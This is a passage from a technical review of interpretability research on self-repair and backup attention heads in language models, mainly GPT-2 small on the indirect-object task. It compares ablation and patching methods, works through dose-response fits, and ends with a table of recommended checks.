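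The direct-effect measure in the last row was built for this task and requires the two competing names as input. It also closely resembles the method Wang and colleagues used to choose the eight heads, so its 0.971 is partly circular.

A list can have a high ROC-AUC and still have other heads mixed in with the backup heads at the top. The top eight heads on the CoAx list include four of the eight documented backup heads, and the top twenty include about six. Ranking by the ratio instead puts all eight in the top twenty. Gong and colleagues kept the subtraction because their result on interactions applies to it directly and because the ratio is unstable when a head's original effect is close to zero.

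CoAx's lead over intact-model methods also depends on how the methods are measured. In an earlier version of the paper, CoAx scored 0.909 and AtP* scored 0.815, a much smaller gap. There are only eight positive examples, so the scores can change considerably if a few heads move up or down the ranking.

AtP* is the best method in the table that uses only the intact model, but two other ways of ranking heads from the intact model do much better. Ranking heads by their attention to "Mary" scores 0.96, and ranking them by how closely the size of their output follows that of the name movers scores 0.93. Both tend to favour late layers, where all eight backup heads are. Among heads in the last three layers only, their scores fall to 0.79 and 0.78, while CoAx stays at 0.91. Attention to the name therefore helps to find backup heads, but is less useful for distinguishing them from other heads in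 the late layers.

Gong and colleagues tested whether any large disturbance would bring out the same heads. They searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, in damage to the logit difference and in the size of the change to the model's output. Removing these sets instead gave an average ROC-AUC of 0.40, slightly worse than guessing, so the ranking depends on which heads are removed.

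Normalisation doesn't explain the result either. Holding the LayerNorm scales at their original values raised the ROC-AUC to 0.983, because rescaling had inflated the apparent growth of unrelated heads.

The documented list is an imperfect standard, since removing the name movers barely increases the importance of three of its heads (L9H0, L10H1 and L10H10). A method that looks for growing importance should leave these heads out, but doing so lowers its score here.

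Gong and colleagues also made a second list without removing any heads, by selecting those that attend to the right name and copy it but contribute little in the intact model. This gave five heads, including three from the original eight, and CoAx recovered them with a ROC-AUC of 0.983. The other two were L11H1 and L11H6, and L11H6 is the ninth backup head on Ahmad and colleagues' list.

### Whether these heads carry the repair

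A head can become more important without changing its output if the rest of the model comes to depend on it more. Gong and colleagues tested whether the selected heads respond when the name movers are removed. During this test, they froze other heads at their original outputs so that those heads couldn't compensate.

Freezing the top eight heads on the CoAx list lowered the logit difference by a further 0.90. Freezing the eight documented backup heads lowered it by 0.57, and freezing random sets of eight lowered it by 0.27 on average, with wide variation. The selected heads' reactions evidently help keep "Mary" ahead.

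Freezing the top eight heads from AtP* caused a drop of 1.36, even though none of them was a documented backup. Freezing the eight heads whose output size best tracked that of the name movers caused a drop of 1.97. In the earlier version of the paper, that second group included the suppressing heads L10H7 and L11H10. Freezing these two heads at their original outputs keeps them lowering "Mary" as strongly as before, so part of the 1.97 probably comes from preventing their suppression from weakening. The freezing test shows that a group's reaction matters, but not whether the group supplies the name or suppresses it less.

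CoAx should separate these two cases better. A suppressing head normally has less effect once there is little left to suppress, so its score should be negative, while a backup head's effect grows. The exception is a head such as L11H2, which goes from harming the prediction to helping it. Its role changes more than any other backup head's, but the size of its effect shrinks, so the logit difference alone would give it a negative score. CoAx is computed over the whole vocabulary, so it may still detect the change.

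Much of the repair comes from heads outside the documented list of backup heads. In the intact model, the three name movers directly contribute 2.52 to the logit difference. Removing them raises the contribution of the eight backup heads from 0.57 to 1.68, a gain of 1.11, and that of all the remaining heads from −0.77 to 0.39, a gain of 1.17. Part of this second gain comes from L10H7 and L11H10, which suppress "Mary" less once the name movers are gone.

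### Completing a circuit

Gong and colleagues also tested whether adding the heads from CoAx makes a circuit more complete, meaning that removing the name movers affects it as it affects the full model. A circuit without backup heads had an incompleteness of 0.47. Adding the top eight heads from CoAx reduced this to 0.24, while adding random heads instead gave 0.50.

The circuit with the documented backup heads had an incompleteness of 0.30, slightly worse than the circuit with the heads from CoAx, possibly because the original list is missing some heads that compensate. But the lowest incompleteness, 0.18, came from choosing the heads with the largest effect after the removal, without subtracting their effect before it. That selection contained only one of the documented backup heads, so a circuit can evidently match the model's response well without containing the right backup heads.

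The researchers therefore also removed the name movers together with each selection of eight heads, and compared the result with removing the name movers and the documented backup heads. On a typical prompt, the two logit differences were 0.99 apart for CoAx's selection and 1.24 apart for a random one, a statistically clear but small advantage for CoAx. Choosing the selection that did the most damage would have favoured AtP*, whose selection cut accuracy to 18%, compared with 71% for the documented heads and 78% for CoAx's selection.

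Even with their backups, the copying heads are only part of how the model solves the task. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, used conditional co-ablation on two retrained versions of GPT-2 small. Circuits of 10 to 14 components fell far short of either model's performance. In a separate search, both models needed about 1,000 of the 32,491 connections between components to recover 85% of their performance.

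### Other tasks and other models

No other circuit has a documented list of individual backup heads, so Gong and colleagues had to test the method differently elsewhere. In GPT-2 small, they removed name movers, S-inhibition heads, induction heads and duplicate token heads, one kind at a time. They then compared each remaining head's CoAx score with how much freezing that head reduced the repair.

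The correlation between the two rankings was positive in 11 of 12 tests, but it averaged only 0.12, where 1 would mean identical rankings. It was highest for name movers, at 0.20, and close to zero for duplicate token heads. A high CoAx score is therefore weak evidence that a particular head is responsible for the repair, even in the IOI task.

The researchers tested the eight models outside the GPT-2 family on repeated sequences of random tokens. They first removed the four strongest induction heads in each model, then ten more heads chosen by various methods, and measured how much less likely the model became to continue the repetition. The table shows each drop divided by the drop from removing the same four heads and ten random ones.

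| Model | CoAx | AtP* | Next-strongest induction heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 1.88 | 1.89 | 1.91 |
| Pythia-410M | 6.57 | 4.41 | 4.87 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 4.98 | 3.76 | 3.74 |
| GPT-Neo-1.3B | 4.60 | 7.68 | 6.94 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.99 | 2.12 | 2.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 22.46 | 22.36 | 3.68 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 2.80 | 3.52 | 4.05 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 2.89 | 2.11 | 1.84 |

CoAx beat random heads in every model, but AtP*, which uses only the intact model, scored slightly higher when averaged over model families (6.86 to 6.70). Induction is a poor test of whether a method can find hidden heads, because many induction heads work at the same time and are already visible in the intact model. The results show that CoAx can find heads that matter for a behaviour in larger models, but not that those models have backup heads like GPT-2 small's.

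The earlier version of the paper includes a test closer to the original one. In GPT-2 Medium and Large, the researchers located the name movers automatically, removed them and ran CoAx. The outputs of the selected heads grew by 5% and 13% on average, while the rest of the model barely changed. The method found little on a task that involves comparing years, which relies mostly on MLPs. Searching only among attention heads will miss repair by MLPs.

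### Choosing which heads to remove

CoAx requires the analyst to identify the copying heads first. The list doesn't have to be complete, since using just one of the three name movers gives a ROC-AUC of 0.94. Including the wrong heads does more harm than leaving out copying heads. The ROC-AUC falls to 0.74 when four unrelated heads are added to the three name movers, and it is 0.69 when the S-inhibition heads are used instead of the name movers.

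Self-repair can make the copying heads hard to find. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the effect of L9H9, the strongest name mover, in two ways. Replacing its output in a normal run lowered the logit difference by only 0.29, ranking it 12th among the model's heads. Putting its normal output into a run on a sentence with three unrelated names raised the logit difference by 2.58, ranking it first.

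The second measurement, an example of denoising, can also reveal some backup heads. The four backup heads that behave most like name movers ranked between 4th and 12th by this measure, but between 15th and 128th when the researchers replaced their outputs in a normal run. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) proposes combining the two methods, because standard searches miss parts of a circuit where any one of several paths is enough.

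Denoising doesn't require knowing which heads do the copying, but it can't find a backup head that is inactive in the intact model. It transplants a head's normal output, and an inactive head has no output to transplant. To find such a head, the analyst must remove whatever keeps it inactive, which takes at least a good guess about which heads do the copying.

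## Varying the copied signal by degrees: repair as a fixed opposing response

Removing the copying heads shows how a backup head behaves with and without the copied signal, but not at levels in between. The head might stay inactive until most of the signal is gone, or it might compensate slightly for every small loss. To tell these apart, Ahmad and colleagues varied the signal by degrees. They conclude that what looks like self-repair usually involves no component switching on. In their account, some later components always oppose the signal from earlier ones, in proportion to its strength, so when an ablation removes the signal, the opposition disappears too.

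### The dose scale

The method needs pairs of matched prompts with opposite right answers. For the IOI task, a pair is the same sentence with the two names exchanged, so that "Mary" is right in one version and "John" in the other. If a component has the value a on one prompt and a′ on its partner, then

m = (a + a′) / 2

Δ = a′ − a

The midpoint m is what the two prompts have in common, and Δ is the difference between them. Overwriting the component with some value v gives it the dose

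λ(v) = 2(m − v) / Δ

The component's original value is a dose of +1, and its value on the partner prompt is a dose of −1. At 0, the midpoint, the component no longer favours either answer. Doses below −1 push harder towards the opposite answer than the partner prompt does.

Every ablation replaces a component's value with another value, so every ablation has a dose. If a neuron has the value 3 on a prompt and 1 on the partner prompt, then m is 2, Δ is −2, and the formula reduces to λ = v − 2.

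| Ablation | Replacement value | Dose |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −2 |
| Mean | 2.4, the average over many prompts | +0.4 |
| Resample | 3.5, from some other prompt | +1.5 |

In this example, zero ablation reverses the signal and doubles its strength, mean ablation leaves 40% of it, and resample ablation strengthens it, though the experimenter did not choose any of these signal levels.

The dose also changes from pair to pair. If the neuron's two values were 2.1 and 1.9, the same mean ablation would have a dose of +4, because the formula divides by a much smaller difference. Ahmad and colleagues found doses as large as 5.1 under mean ablation. Resampling from other prompts of the same task is about equally likely to pick a donor prompt with the same answer or the opposite one. A donor with the same answer gives a dose near +1, which changes almost nothing, and one with the opposite answer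 gives a dose near −1.

In GPT-2 small, mean ablation of the two name movers in layer 9 had a median dose of almost exactly 0, so it typically removes their preference for one name. But the dose fell outside −1 to +1 in 8% of pairs for L9H9 and 40% for L9H6. Also, because a head's output is a vector, its average can differ from both outputs of a pair in ways that a single number doesn't capture.

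### A line or a switch

With an earlier component held at some dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured what a later one contributes. They replaced the later component's value with its value on the partner prompt and recorded how far the right answer's lead fell. This is its contribution E, which is negative if the component was working against the right answer. Everything further on can react to the replacement, so E includes indirect effects. They propose that

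E(λ) = own + γλ

The first term, own, is the later component's contribution at a dose of 0, which comes from information that reaches it by other routes. The slope γ is how strongly the component responds to the earlier signal. A component with a positive slope is a relay, which supports the answer more when the signal is stronger. A counterweight has a negative slope, so its contribution falls as the signal grows and rises as the signal weakens.

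Neuron 8,773 in layer 31 of Mistral-7B is a counterweight with an own term of −0.39 and a slope of −0.40. Its predicted contribution, the own term plus the slope times the dose, is −0.79 in the intact model (a dose of +1), −0.39 at a dose of 0, and about zero at −1. The measured averages were −0.76 at +1 and +0.04 at −1. An ablation that brought the dose to 0 would raise this neuron's contribution by about 0.40. Rushing and Nanda's formula would count that rise as self-repair, even though the neuron would still be lowering the right answer's lead.

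A component that switches on only after a loss would produce a different curve, with its contribution staying at the resting level as the signal weakened and then rising from some threshold. Comparing an intact run with an ablated one can't reveal this difference, because it gives only two points, which a straight line always fits.

A straight line doesn't rule out every kind of backup, though. A head that supplies whatever is missing from a fixed total of 1 would contribute 0 at a dose of +1, 1 at a dose of 0, and 2 at −1. Its own term is 1 and its slope is −1, so it fits the formula perfectly and counts as a counterweight, yet it contributes nothing in the intact model. Telling whether a head is dormant requires its contribution at +1, which is own + γ, and not just the slope γ.

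### True and false statements in four models

In their main experiments, Ahmad and colleagues asked instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B to judge whether statements were true or false. The statements came in pairs that differed only in the fact asserted, and the researchers kept the pairs that each model judged correctly, between 478 and 598 per model. In each model, replacing the values of one or two neurons with their values from the partner statement removed 53% to 57% of the right answer's lead. The researchers varied how much of the partner statement's signal they copied into these neurons.

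They chose the later components from the weights alone, looking for those that most strongly promote or suppress words such as "true", "fake" and "wrong". Two thirds were single MLP neurons, and most of the rest were single directions within an attention head's output. Of the 81 that the core neurons could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those 68 were counterweights. The 13 without a reliable slope may still be connected to the core neurons, since six of them only narrowly missed the threshold.

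The proportion of counterweights is weak evidence about later components in general, because only those that write words about truth were selected. It also varied by model. All 18 selected components in Llama were counterweights, while Mistral had 11 counterweights and 8 relays. The untuned base models showed the same responses, so instruction tuning didn't create them.

The researchers fitted each line to measurements at doses +1, 0 and −1, then tested it, unchanged, at +½ and −½. The lines explained from 65% (in Mistral) to 91% (in Llama) of the variance at these new doses. A typical error was 9% of the component's full range.

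This test is weaker than it sounds, as Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge. The new doses lie between the fitted ones, so any smooth curve through the same points should predict them fairly well. A quadratic through the three fitted points had about a sixth of the line's squared error, and joining neighbouring points had about a quarter. The line's root-mean-square error was nearly five standard errors, so the curvature is real, but allowing for it typically changed the slopes by no more than 2.5%. At doses beyond −1, the responses levelled off and most of the lines no longer fit.

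The results therefore support a gradual, roughly proportional response between +1 and −1, and count against a component that does nothing until half the signal is gone. They can't exclude a threshold close to the intact state, because nothing was measured between +1 and +½.

The weights also partly predict the size of the slopes. For each later component, the researchers measured how closely the vector that the core neurons write matches the vectors that the component reads. This match had a rank correlation of 0.55 to 0.82 with slope size, depending on the model. However, it doesn't predict the sign of the response, and it correlates about as well with each component's effect in the intact model, so it isn't specific to the slope.

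### The indirect object task

The IOI task is a fairer test in one respect, because other researchers had already chosen the heads and labelled their roles. Ahmad and colleagues varied the name movers L9H6 and L9H9 together on 300 pairs of prompts. Ten of the documented heads can respond to the change because they are in layers 10 and 11, but the backup heads L9H0 and L9H7 can't because they are in the same layer as the name movers.

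| Head | Role | Slope γ | Standard error | Follows the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L10H7 | Suppressing | −0.886 | 0.021 | Yes |
| L11H2 | Backup | −0.127 | 0.010 | Yes |
| L10H2 | Backup | −0.084 | 0.006 | Yes |
| L11H6 | Backup | −0.058 | 0.005 | Yes |
| L10H0 | Name mover | −0.055 | 0.012 | Yes |
| L11H10 | Suppressing | −0.035 | 0.025 | No |
| L11H9 | Backup | −0.018 | 0.002 | Yes |
| L10H10 | Backup | −0.018 | 0.007 | Yes |
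| L10H6 | Backup | −0.012 | 0.007 | No |
| L10H1 | Backup | −0.004 | 0.006 | No |

A head counts as following the law here if its slope is reliably different from zero and any curvature is smaller than the slope. Seven heads meet both conditions, and all are counterweights. Of the 40 averages at the half doses, only two were more than two standard errors from the lines, both for L10H7 at −½.

L10H7 has the largest slope in the table, seven times the next largest. The slopes of all seven backup heads add up to only 0.32, a little over a third of L10H7's. McDougall and colleagues attributed a smaller share of the repair, 39%, to the two suppressing heads, but they used direct effects, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Slopes also include indirect effects, which overlap, so their sum is only a rough guide.

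L11H2 and L10H2 respond the most of any backup heads. They also gained the most importance when Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the outputs of all three name movers, so the ranking doesn't depend on varying the copied signal by degrees.

Leaving the third name mover, L10H0, free to respond may have made some slopes too small. L10H0 has a negative slope, so it supports the right name more as the other two support it less. The heads in layer 11 can read what L10H0 writes, and might respond more strongly if L10H0 lost its signal too. The true/false task gives some reason to expect this, because in models with two core neurons, varying both produced larger responses than varying either one alone. At low doses, the joint response exceeded the sum of the two separate responses.

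The slopes in the table also can't be compared directly with those from the true/false task. In the reported IOI fits, each head's replacement value came from an intact run on the partner prompt, whereas in the true/false task it came from a run at the matching dose. By Ahmad and colleagues' formula, using the intact run halves every slope. That probably explains why they give L11H10's slope as −0.035 in one place and −0.070 in another. When they used the true/false method on the IOI task, all ten heads had reliable slopes, including L10H1 and L10H6, but the fitted lines predicted the half doses less well.

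The twelve documented heads in layer 9 or earlier served as a control, because they can't respond to the two name movers. None had a reliable slope. But the result depends heavily on the measurement from the intact model. Without it, one of these earlier heads, L8H10, passes the test and two of the ten later heads no longer do. So the count of seven is not firm, though L10H7's large slope hardly depends on such details.

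### Why L11H10 doesn't fit

L11H10, the second suppressing head, is the one clear exception. Its contribution falls and then rises as the dose goes down, and a straight line explains only 41% of the variation.

The likely reason is that L10H7 comes between L11H10 and the name movers. As the name movers copy "Mary" less, L11H10 has less to suppress. But L10H7 also suppresses "Mary" less, which leaves L11H10 more to suppress. McDougall and colleagues had already found that L11H10 suppresses more when L10H7 suppresses less.

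Ahmad and colleagues tested this by varying L10H7 together with the two name movers, so that L10H7 could no longer react on its own. L11H10's response became nearly linear, with a straight line explaining 97% of the variation, and its slope went from −0.070 to −0.270. The slopes of the other heads changed far less, by factors between 0.73 and 1.08.

The researchers added L10H7 only after they saw the exception, which would normally be a reason for doubt, but the explanation agrees with independent evidence about the same two heads, and the change was specific to L11H10. The result also shows that a head's slope depends on which other heads can react. A small slope may mean that the head hardly responds to the copied signal, or that another head cancels its response.

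### The coupling in the query weights

A later head can read the name movers' output through its queries, its keys or its values. The researchers used only the weights to measure how strongly the name movers' output feeds into each of these in the ten heads. The heads' ranking on the query measure had a correlation of 0.82 with their ranking by slope size. The correlations for keys and values were slightly negative and indistinguishable from zero.

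This agrees with McDougall and colleagues' finding that the name movers change where the later heads attend. With only ten heads, the correlation is good evidence that the response runs through the queries, but it isn't enough to predict any particular head's slope.

### Are backup heads dormant?

Wang and colleagues first described backup heads as copying names to the output only when the name movers are ablated. Gong and colleagues likewise describe them as dormant until the name movers fail. Ahmad and colleagues reply that the reported backup is the release of a response that was already active.

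The eight backup heads are already active in the intact model, where together they add 0.57 to the logit difference. The best evidence for a proportional response comes from Gong and colleagues' appendix. They scaled down the outputs of all three name movers in steps. At each step they removed other heads and measured how much further the logit difference fell, averaging separately over the eight backup heads and over random heads.

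| Share of name movers' output removed | Further drop, backup heads | Further drop, random heads |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.047 | −0.004 |
| 25% | 0.062 | −0.009 |
| 50% | 0.076 | −0.014 |
| 75% | 0.090 | −0.019 |
| 100% | 0.104 | −0.023 |

Each quarter of the signal removed makes the backup heads more important by about the same amount, and nearly half of their final importance is there from the start. This experiment fills two gaps in the dose experiment by including the third name mover and deleting the signal instead of swapping it. But it averages over eight heads, and that average could rise evenly even if individual heads switched on at different points. The random heads also changed in even steps, though in the opposite direction, so an even change isn't unique to backup heads.

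Swapping and deleting could affect a backup head differently. In a swap, the name movers are copying something at every dose from +1 to −1. At 0 they write both names at half strength, and at −1 they copy "John" as strongly as they normally copy "Mary". A head that takes over only when no name is being copied might therefore hardly respond to a swap, and a deletion would be needed to reveal it.

L10H6 may be such a head. Gong and colleagues use it as their example of a dormant backup. In the intact model, it gives 29% of its attention to "Mary" but directly adds only 0.07 to the logit difference. Its direct contribution rises to 0.21 when the name movers are removed. In the dose experiment, however, its slope was within two standard errors of zero. The third name mover, L10H0, can't explain this discrepancy because it is in the same layer as L10H6 and so can't change what L10H6 writes. The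 discrepancy might come from swapping versus deleting, or from measuring direct effects in one study and total effects in the other.

The word "counterweight" also covers both suppressing heads such as L10H7 and backup heads such as L11H2, although only a backup head can supply "Mary" itself. The slopes don't distinguish the two, so telling them apart requires measuring each head's effect on the logits of both names, before and after the change.

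Ahmad and colleagues extend their argument to self-repair in general. Rushing and Nanda had concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single explanation. On the dose account, much of the noise comes from the ablation itself. In the earlier example, the dose was +0.4 under mean ablation and +1.5 under resample ablation. A counterweight with a slope of −0.4 would contribute 0.24 more under mean ablation and 0.20 less under resample ablation, so the same fixed response would look like repair in the first case and further damage in the second.

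That could explain some of the variation between tokens, but nobody has tested it on the ordinary text that Rushing and Nanda used. A dose can only be defined relative to a matched prompt with the opposite answer, which most passages lack. The account also omits the repair that comes from normalisation when a component is deleted.

They also concede that their results don't rule out a component that has almost no connection to the signal in the intact model but switches on after an ablation. A direct test would scale all three name movers towards zero, with several small steps near full strength, and plot each backup head's response separately. A head that responds in proportion would start to change at the first step, while a dormant one wouldn't change until the signal fell below some threshold.

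## What single-head experiments can show about which head chose an entity

Removing a copying head changes the output of later heads, whether the backup heads were dormant or already slightly active. The measured effect of the removal depends on which of these changes the experimenter allows. An invented example shows this more clearly than real data, where many heads change at once.

Suppose a model gets the prompt "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is", and a copying head adds 3.0 to the logit of "Tokyo", the wrong answer. A later suppressing head subtracts 1.2, which leaves "Tokyo" at 1.8. Other components give "Beijing" a logit of 2.0, so the right answer leads by 0.2. A backup head writes nothing while the copying head works. If a researcher removes the copying head, the suppressing head has nothing to suppress and stops, and the backup head adds 0.8 to "Tokyo". The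 example ignores normalisation, which would rescale these numbers slightly.

| Head removed | New logit of "Tokyo" | Change | Lead of "Beijing" | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying head, later heads frozen | −1.2 | −3.0 | 3.2 | How much does the copying head itself write? |
| Copying head, later heads free | 0.8 | −1.0 | 1.2 | What happens to "Tokyo" if the model has to do without this head? |
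| Backup head alone | 1.8 | 0 | 0.2 | Does the intact model rely on the backup head? |
| Copying and backup heads | 0 | −1.8 | 2.0 | How much support for "Tokyo" depends on the two heads together? |
| Suppressing head alone | 3.0 | +1.2 | −1.0 | How far does the suppressing head hold "Tokyo" down? |

By Rushing and Nanda's formula, self-repair is −1.0 − (−3.0) = 2.0. Removing both the copying head and the backup head lowers "Tokyo" by 0.8 more than removing the copying head alone, so 0.8 of the repair comes from the backup head. The other 1.2 comes from suppression ending.

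None of the three heads raises the logit for "Beijing", so none of them chose it in the sense of supplying it. The suppressing head is the only one of the three whose removal changes the answer, but that depends on the narrow margin. If the logit for "Beijing" were 4.0, removing the suppressing head would still raise "Tokyo" by 1.2, but the answer would stay the same. At the actual margin, removing any component that supplies more than 0.2 of the logit for "Beijing" would also change the answer. An experiment can therefore show that the model would have output "Tokyo" on this prompt without a certain head, but not that this head alone chose "Beijing".

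### Mistakes from running only one experiment

A researcher who removes the copying head and lets the later heads respond would measure an effect of 1.0, a third of what the head writes. The suppressing head's effect is 1.2, so a ranking by size would put it above the head that triggers it. Heimersheim and Nanda think that important heads usually remain visible because backup is incomplete. In the Hydra experiments, about 30% of the original effect remained, which they consider relatively large. But if the backup head in the example added 1.8 instead of 0.8, removing the copying head would have no effect on "Tokyo", and a head that writes 3.0 would seem irrelevant.

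The frozen experiment can mislead in the opposite direction. A developer who switched off the copying head to stop the model from saying "Tokyo" would lower its logit by 1.0, not 3.0.

Removing the backup head alone changes nothing, so it looks irrelevant until the researcher removes the copying head too.

The suppressing head seems to help the model answer correctly on this prompt, because the model outputs "Tokyo" without it. If the prompt were "The capital of China is Beijing. The capital of China is", the same head would lower the logit for "Beijing" and seem harmful. L10H7 in GPT-2 small could be called harmful or helpful, since it lowers the logit for the right name in the IOI task and for the false answer in the "Redefine" prompts.

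Counting right answers would be even more misleading. "Beijing" is the top answer in every row of the table except the last, so a researcher who recorded only the top answer would credit the suppressing head with the whole effect and the copying head with none. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that such all-or-nothing scores can single out whichever component happens to push the model over the threshold.

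They also describe a problem with negative heads that they consider unsolved. Suppose that the 3.0 came from two copying heads, one adding 1.8 and the other 1.2. A proposed circuit with only the stronger copying head would give "Tokyo" a logit of 1.8, the same as the full model, because the effects of the omitted copying head and the omitted suppressing head cancel out. Comparing the whole output distribution with the KL divergence, as some researchers do, wouldn't help on this prompt because the outputs are identical. Removing the stronger copying head from both the model and the circuit would expose the difference, since the model still has the weaker one.

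### Necessary, sufficient and active

Ablation and noising test whether a component is necessary, and denoising tests whether it is sufficient. A review of interpretability research, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), defines a sufficient component as one that produces the behaviour when only that component is active. Denoising is a weaker test than this definition requires, because the rest of the model still runs and may contribute to the behaviour.

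*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that a claim of necessity is about what would have happened on a specific input, and must state what stays fixed. In the example, the effect of removing the copying head is −3.0 or −1.0, depending on whether the later heads stay fixed, so "the model needs this head" is ambiguous until the researcher says which effect is meant. The paper also criticises the common step from "changing these heads changes the output" to "these heads are the mechanism", because another set of heads might have worked equally well.

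To test whether the copying head is sufficient, a researcher could insert its output from the original run into a run on "The capital of France is Paris. The capital of China is". "Tokyo" would rise by 3.0, more than the 1.8 it has in the original run, because the suppressing head lowers a word by attending back to it, and "Tokyo" isn't in this prompt.

A head can be sufficient to raise an answer even if it is inactive in the intact model, as the backup head shows. Inserting its output from a run without the copying head into the run on the Paris prompt would raise "Tokyo" by 0.8, yet the head contributes nothing when the intact model reads the Tokyo prompt. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) describes a more extreme case from Makelov and colleagues, who patched a direction with two parts. The first part tracked a concept but had no path to the output, and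 the second could affect the output but was normally dormant. The patch passed the signal from the first part to the second, changing the answer by a route the model had not been using.

The suppressing head is active and is necessary for the model to output "Beijing" on this prompt, but it isn't sufficient. If nothing else supported "Beijing", lowering the score of "Tokyo" would lead the model to output some other word.

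### What each direction of patching misses

Noising misses heads that can replace each other. Denoising instead misses heads that depend on each other, as Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate with a made-up circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron that reads both words raises the probability of "Prize". Restoring the neuron's output in a run on random words brings "Prize" back. Restoring only the head's output doesn't, because the neuron also needs "Peace", which is missing from the random words. Denoising would therefore identify only the neuron, although the model also needs the head. It can likewise identify a late copying head but miss the earlier heads that directed its attention, because the late head's output already reflects their effect.

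*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* treats these arrangements as logic gates. Components form an AND gate if all of them are needed, an OR gate if any one is enough, and an ADDER gate if their contributions add up. Noising can find every connection in AND and ADDER gates, and denoising can find every connection in OR and ADDER gates. A researcher who does both can therefore assign connections found only by noising to AND gates, those found only by denoising to OR gates, and those found by both to ADDER gates.

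The paper also shows that a circuit needs only one branch of each OR gate to reproduce a model's output as well as possible. Two teams could therefore publish different lists of copying heads for the same task, and both would pass the usual test. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) lists backup heads among the reasons to doubt that a behaviour has a single circuit.

The backup head in the example works only when the copying head fails, so it isn't part of a simple OR gate. Even patching in both directions would not detect it.

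### Measuring the interaction

Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that the difference between the two directions is itself a measurement. It takes four runs. Let a be the Tokyo prompt, a′ the Paris prompt, M the copying head's output and Y the logit of "Tokyo":

interaction = Y(a) − Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a, M(a′)) + Y(a′)

Y(a′, M(a)) is the logit of "Tokyo" on the Paris prompt with the head's output from the Tokyo prompt, and Y(a, M(a′)) is its logit on the Tokyo prompt with the head's output from the Paris prompt. If "Tokyo" has a logit of 0 on the unmodified Paris prompt, the interaction is 1.8 − 3.0 − 0.8 + 0 = −2.0. The noising effect always equals the denoising effect plus the interaction. Here that is 3.0 − 2.0 = 1.0, so the rest of the model offsets two thirds of the effect the head can have by itself.

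For L9H9, the strongest name mover in GPT-2 small, the interaction was −2.28. This cancels nearly 90% of the head's denoising effect, so the head looks minor under noising.

Ranking heads by denoising instead can miss heads that the circuit relies on. Nine heads in the IOI circuit help to detect that "John" occurs twice. All nine are among the model's top 26 heads by noising, but only one is in the top 26 by denoising. The other eight have positive interactions, since their signal is useful only when the rest of the model can act on it.

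A negative interaction doesn't prove that a backup exists, because the measurement combines the head's interactions with everything else in the model. Four of the documented backup heads have negative interactions, but three of these four hardly become more important when the name movers are removed. Finding out which heads replace which still requires removing them together.

The interaction also depends on how much the two prompts differ. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that its size is limited by how far the head's output moves, how far the rest of the model's signal moves, and how curved the later computation is. When they swapped the two names in the IOI task, the noising and denoising rankings of GPT-2 small's heads had a correlation of 0.919. With three unrelated names in the second prompt, the correlation fell to 0.509, and in GPT-2 Medium it was 0.15. Noising and denoising agree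 more when the prompts are similar, but similar prompts can miss part of the circuit. With swapped names, noising ranked all four induction heads below the top 26.

This problem is mostly absent from some benchmarks for circuit-finding methods. Of 129 small transformers that a compiler built from known programs, 99 had practically no interactions. A method that does well on these transformers may still fail on a model with backup heads.

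### Choice of prompts, scores and replacement values

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) tested how much such choices affect which heads a researcher finds. Zhang and Nanda ran GPT-2 small on altered IOI sentences, restored one head's original output at a time, and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average.

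Replacing the second "John" with "Mary" and measuring the logit difference revealed both suppressing heads but only one of the three name movers. When the first "John" and the original "Mary" were instead changed to random names, almost every variant of the method found all three name movers. An experiment that changes only which name is repeated can therefore miss most of the heads that copy the answer.

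Using probability as the score can hide suppressing heads. After the swap, "Mary" had an average probability of only 0.03, so no head could lower it by more than that. L11H10 lowered it by 0.022, less than the 0.027 needed for detection. With three unrelated names, the probability of "Mary" was 0.0005, and neither suppressing head was detected using probability. The logit difference could still detect them, because logits have no lower limit.

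Some researchers alter a prompt by adding random noise to a word's embedding instead of replacing the word. Zhang and Nanda found that this noise can disrupt the heads under study. On normal prompts, the name movers' attention to "Mary" averaged 0.58. With noise on the second "John", it fell to 0.26, and their attention to "John" was 0.21. Restoring the S-inhibition heads recovered the whole logit difference when the word had been replaced, but only about half of it when noise had been added. Noise also made one head that normally helps with the task look harmful. Zhang and Nanda recommend replacing the word with a similar one where possible.

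The measured effect of an ablation also depends on what replaces the head's output. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish deletion, which removes information, from spoofing, which inserts misleading information. If the copying head's output is replaced with its output from the Paris prompt, the model loses its copy of "Tokyo" and gains a copy of "Paris", so the measured damage includes both effects.

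Li and Janson reduce spoofing by choosing the replacement that does the least damage on average:

a* = the constant a that minimises the average loss of M(x, a) relative to M(x)

Optimal ablation replaces a component's output with the constant that least harms the model's predictions. On the IOI task, for the median head or MLP layer, it did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resample ablation and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. Much of the damage measured by the usual methods therefore seems to come from spoofing, in which the replacement output misleads later components.

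Optimal ablation doesn't solve the problem of backup and could make it worse. It replaces a component's output with the value that lets the rest of the model perform best, and that may be the value that makes a backup head most active. If a component has a small effect under optimal ablation, the model can perform nearly as well without it, but the intact model may still be using it.

### Checks and their costs

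Reporting the following checks makes a claim about which heads select an entity more convincing. Here, a run is one pass of the model over one prompt.

| Check | Mistake it can prevent | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Give both answers' logits as well as their difference | Confusing promotion with suppression | No extra runs |
| Remove the head with later heads frozen and with later heads free | Understating what the head writes, or overstating the effect of switching it off | Two runs per head |
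| Patch in both directions | Missing heads that depend on or can replace each other | Two shared runs, then two per head |
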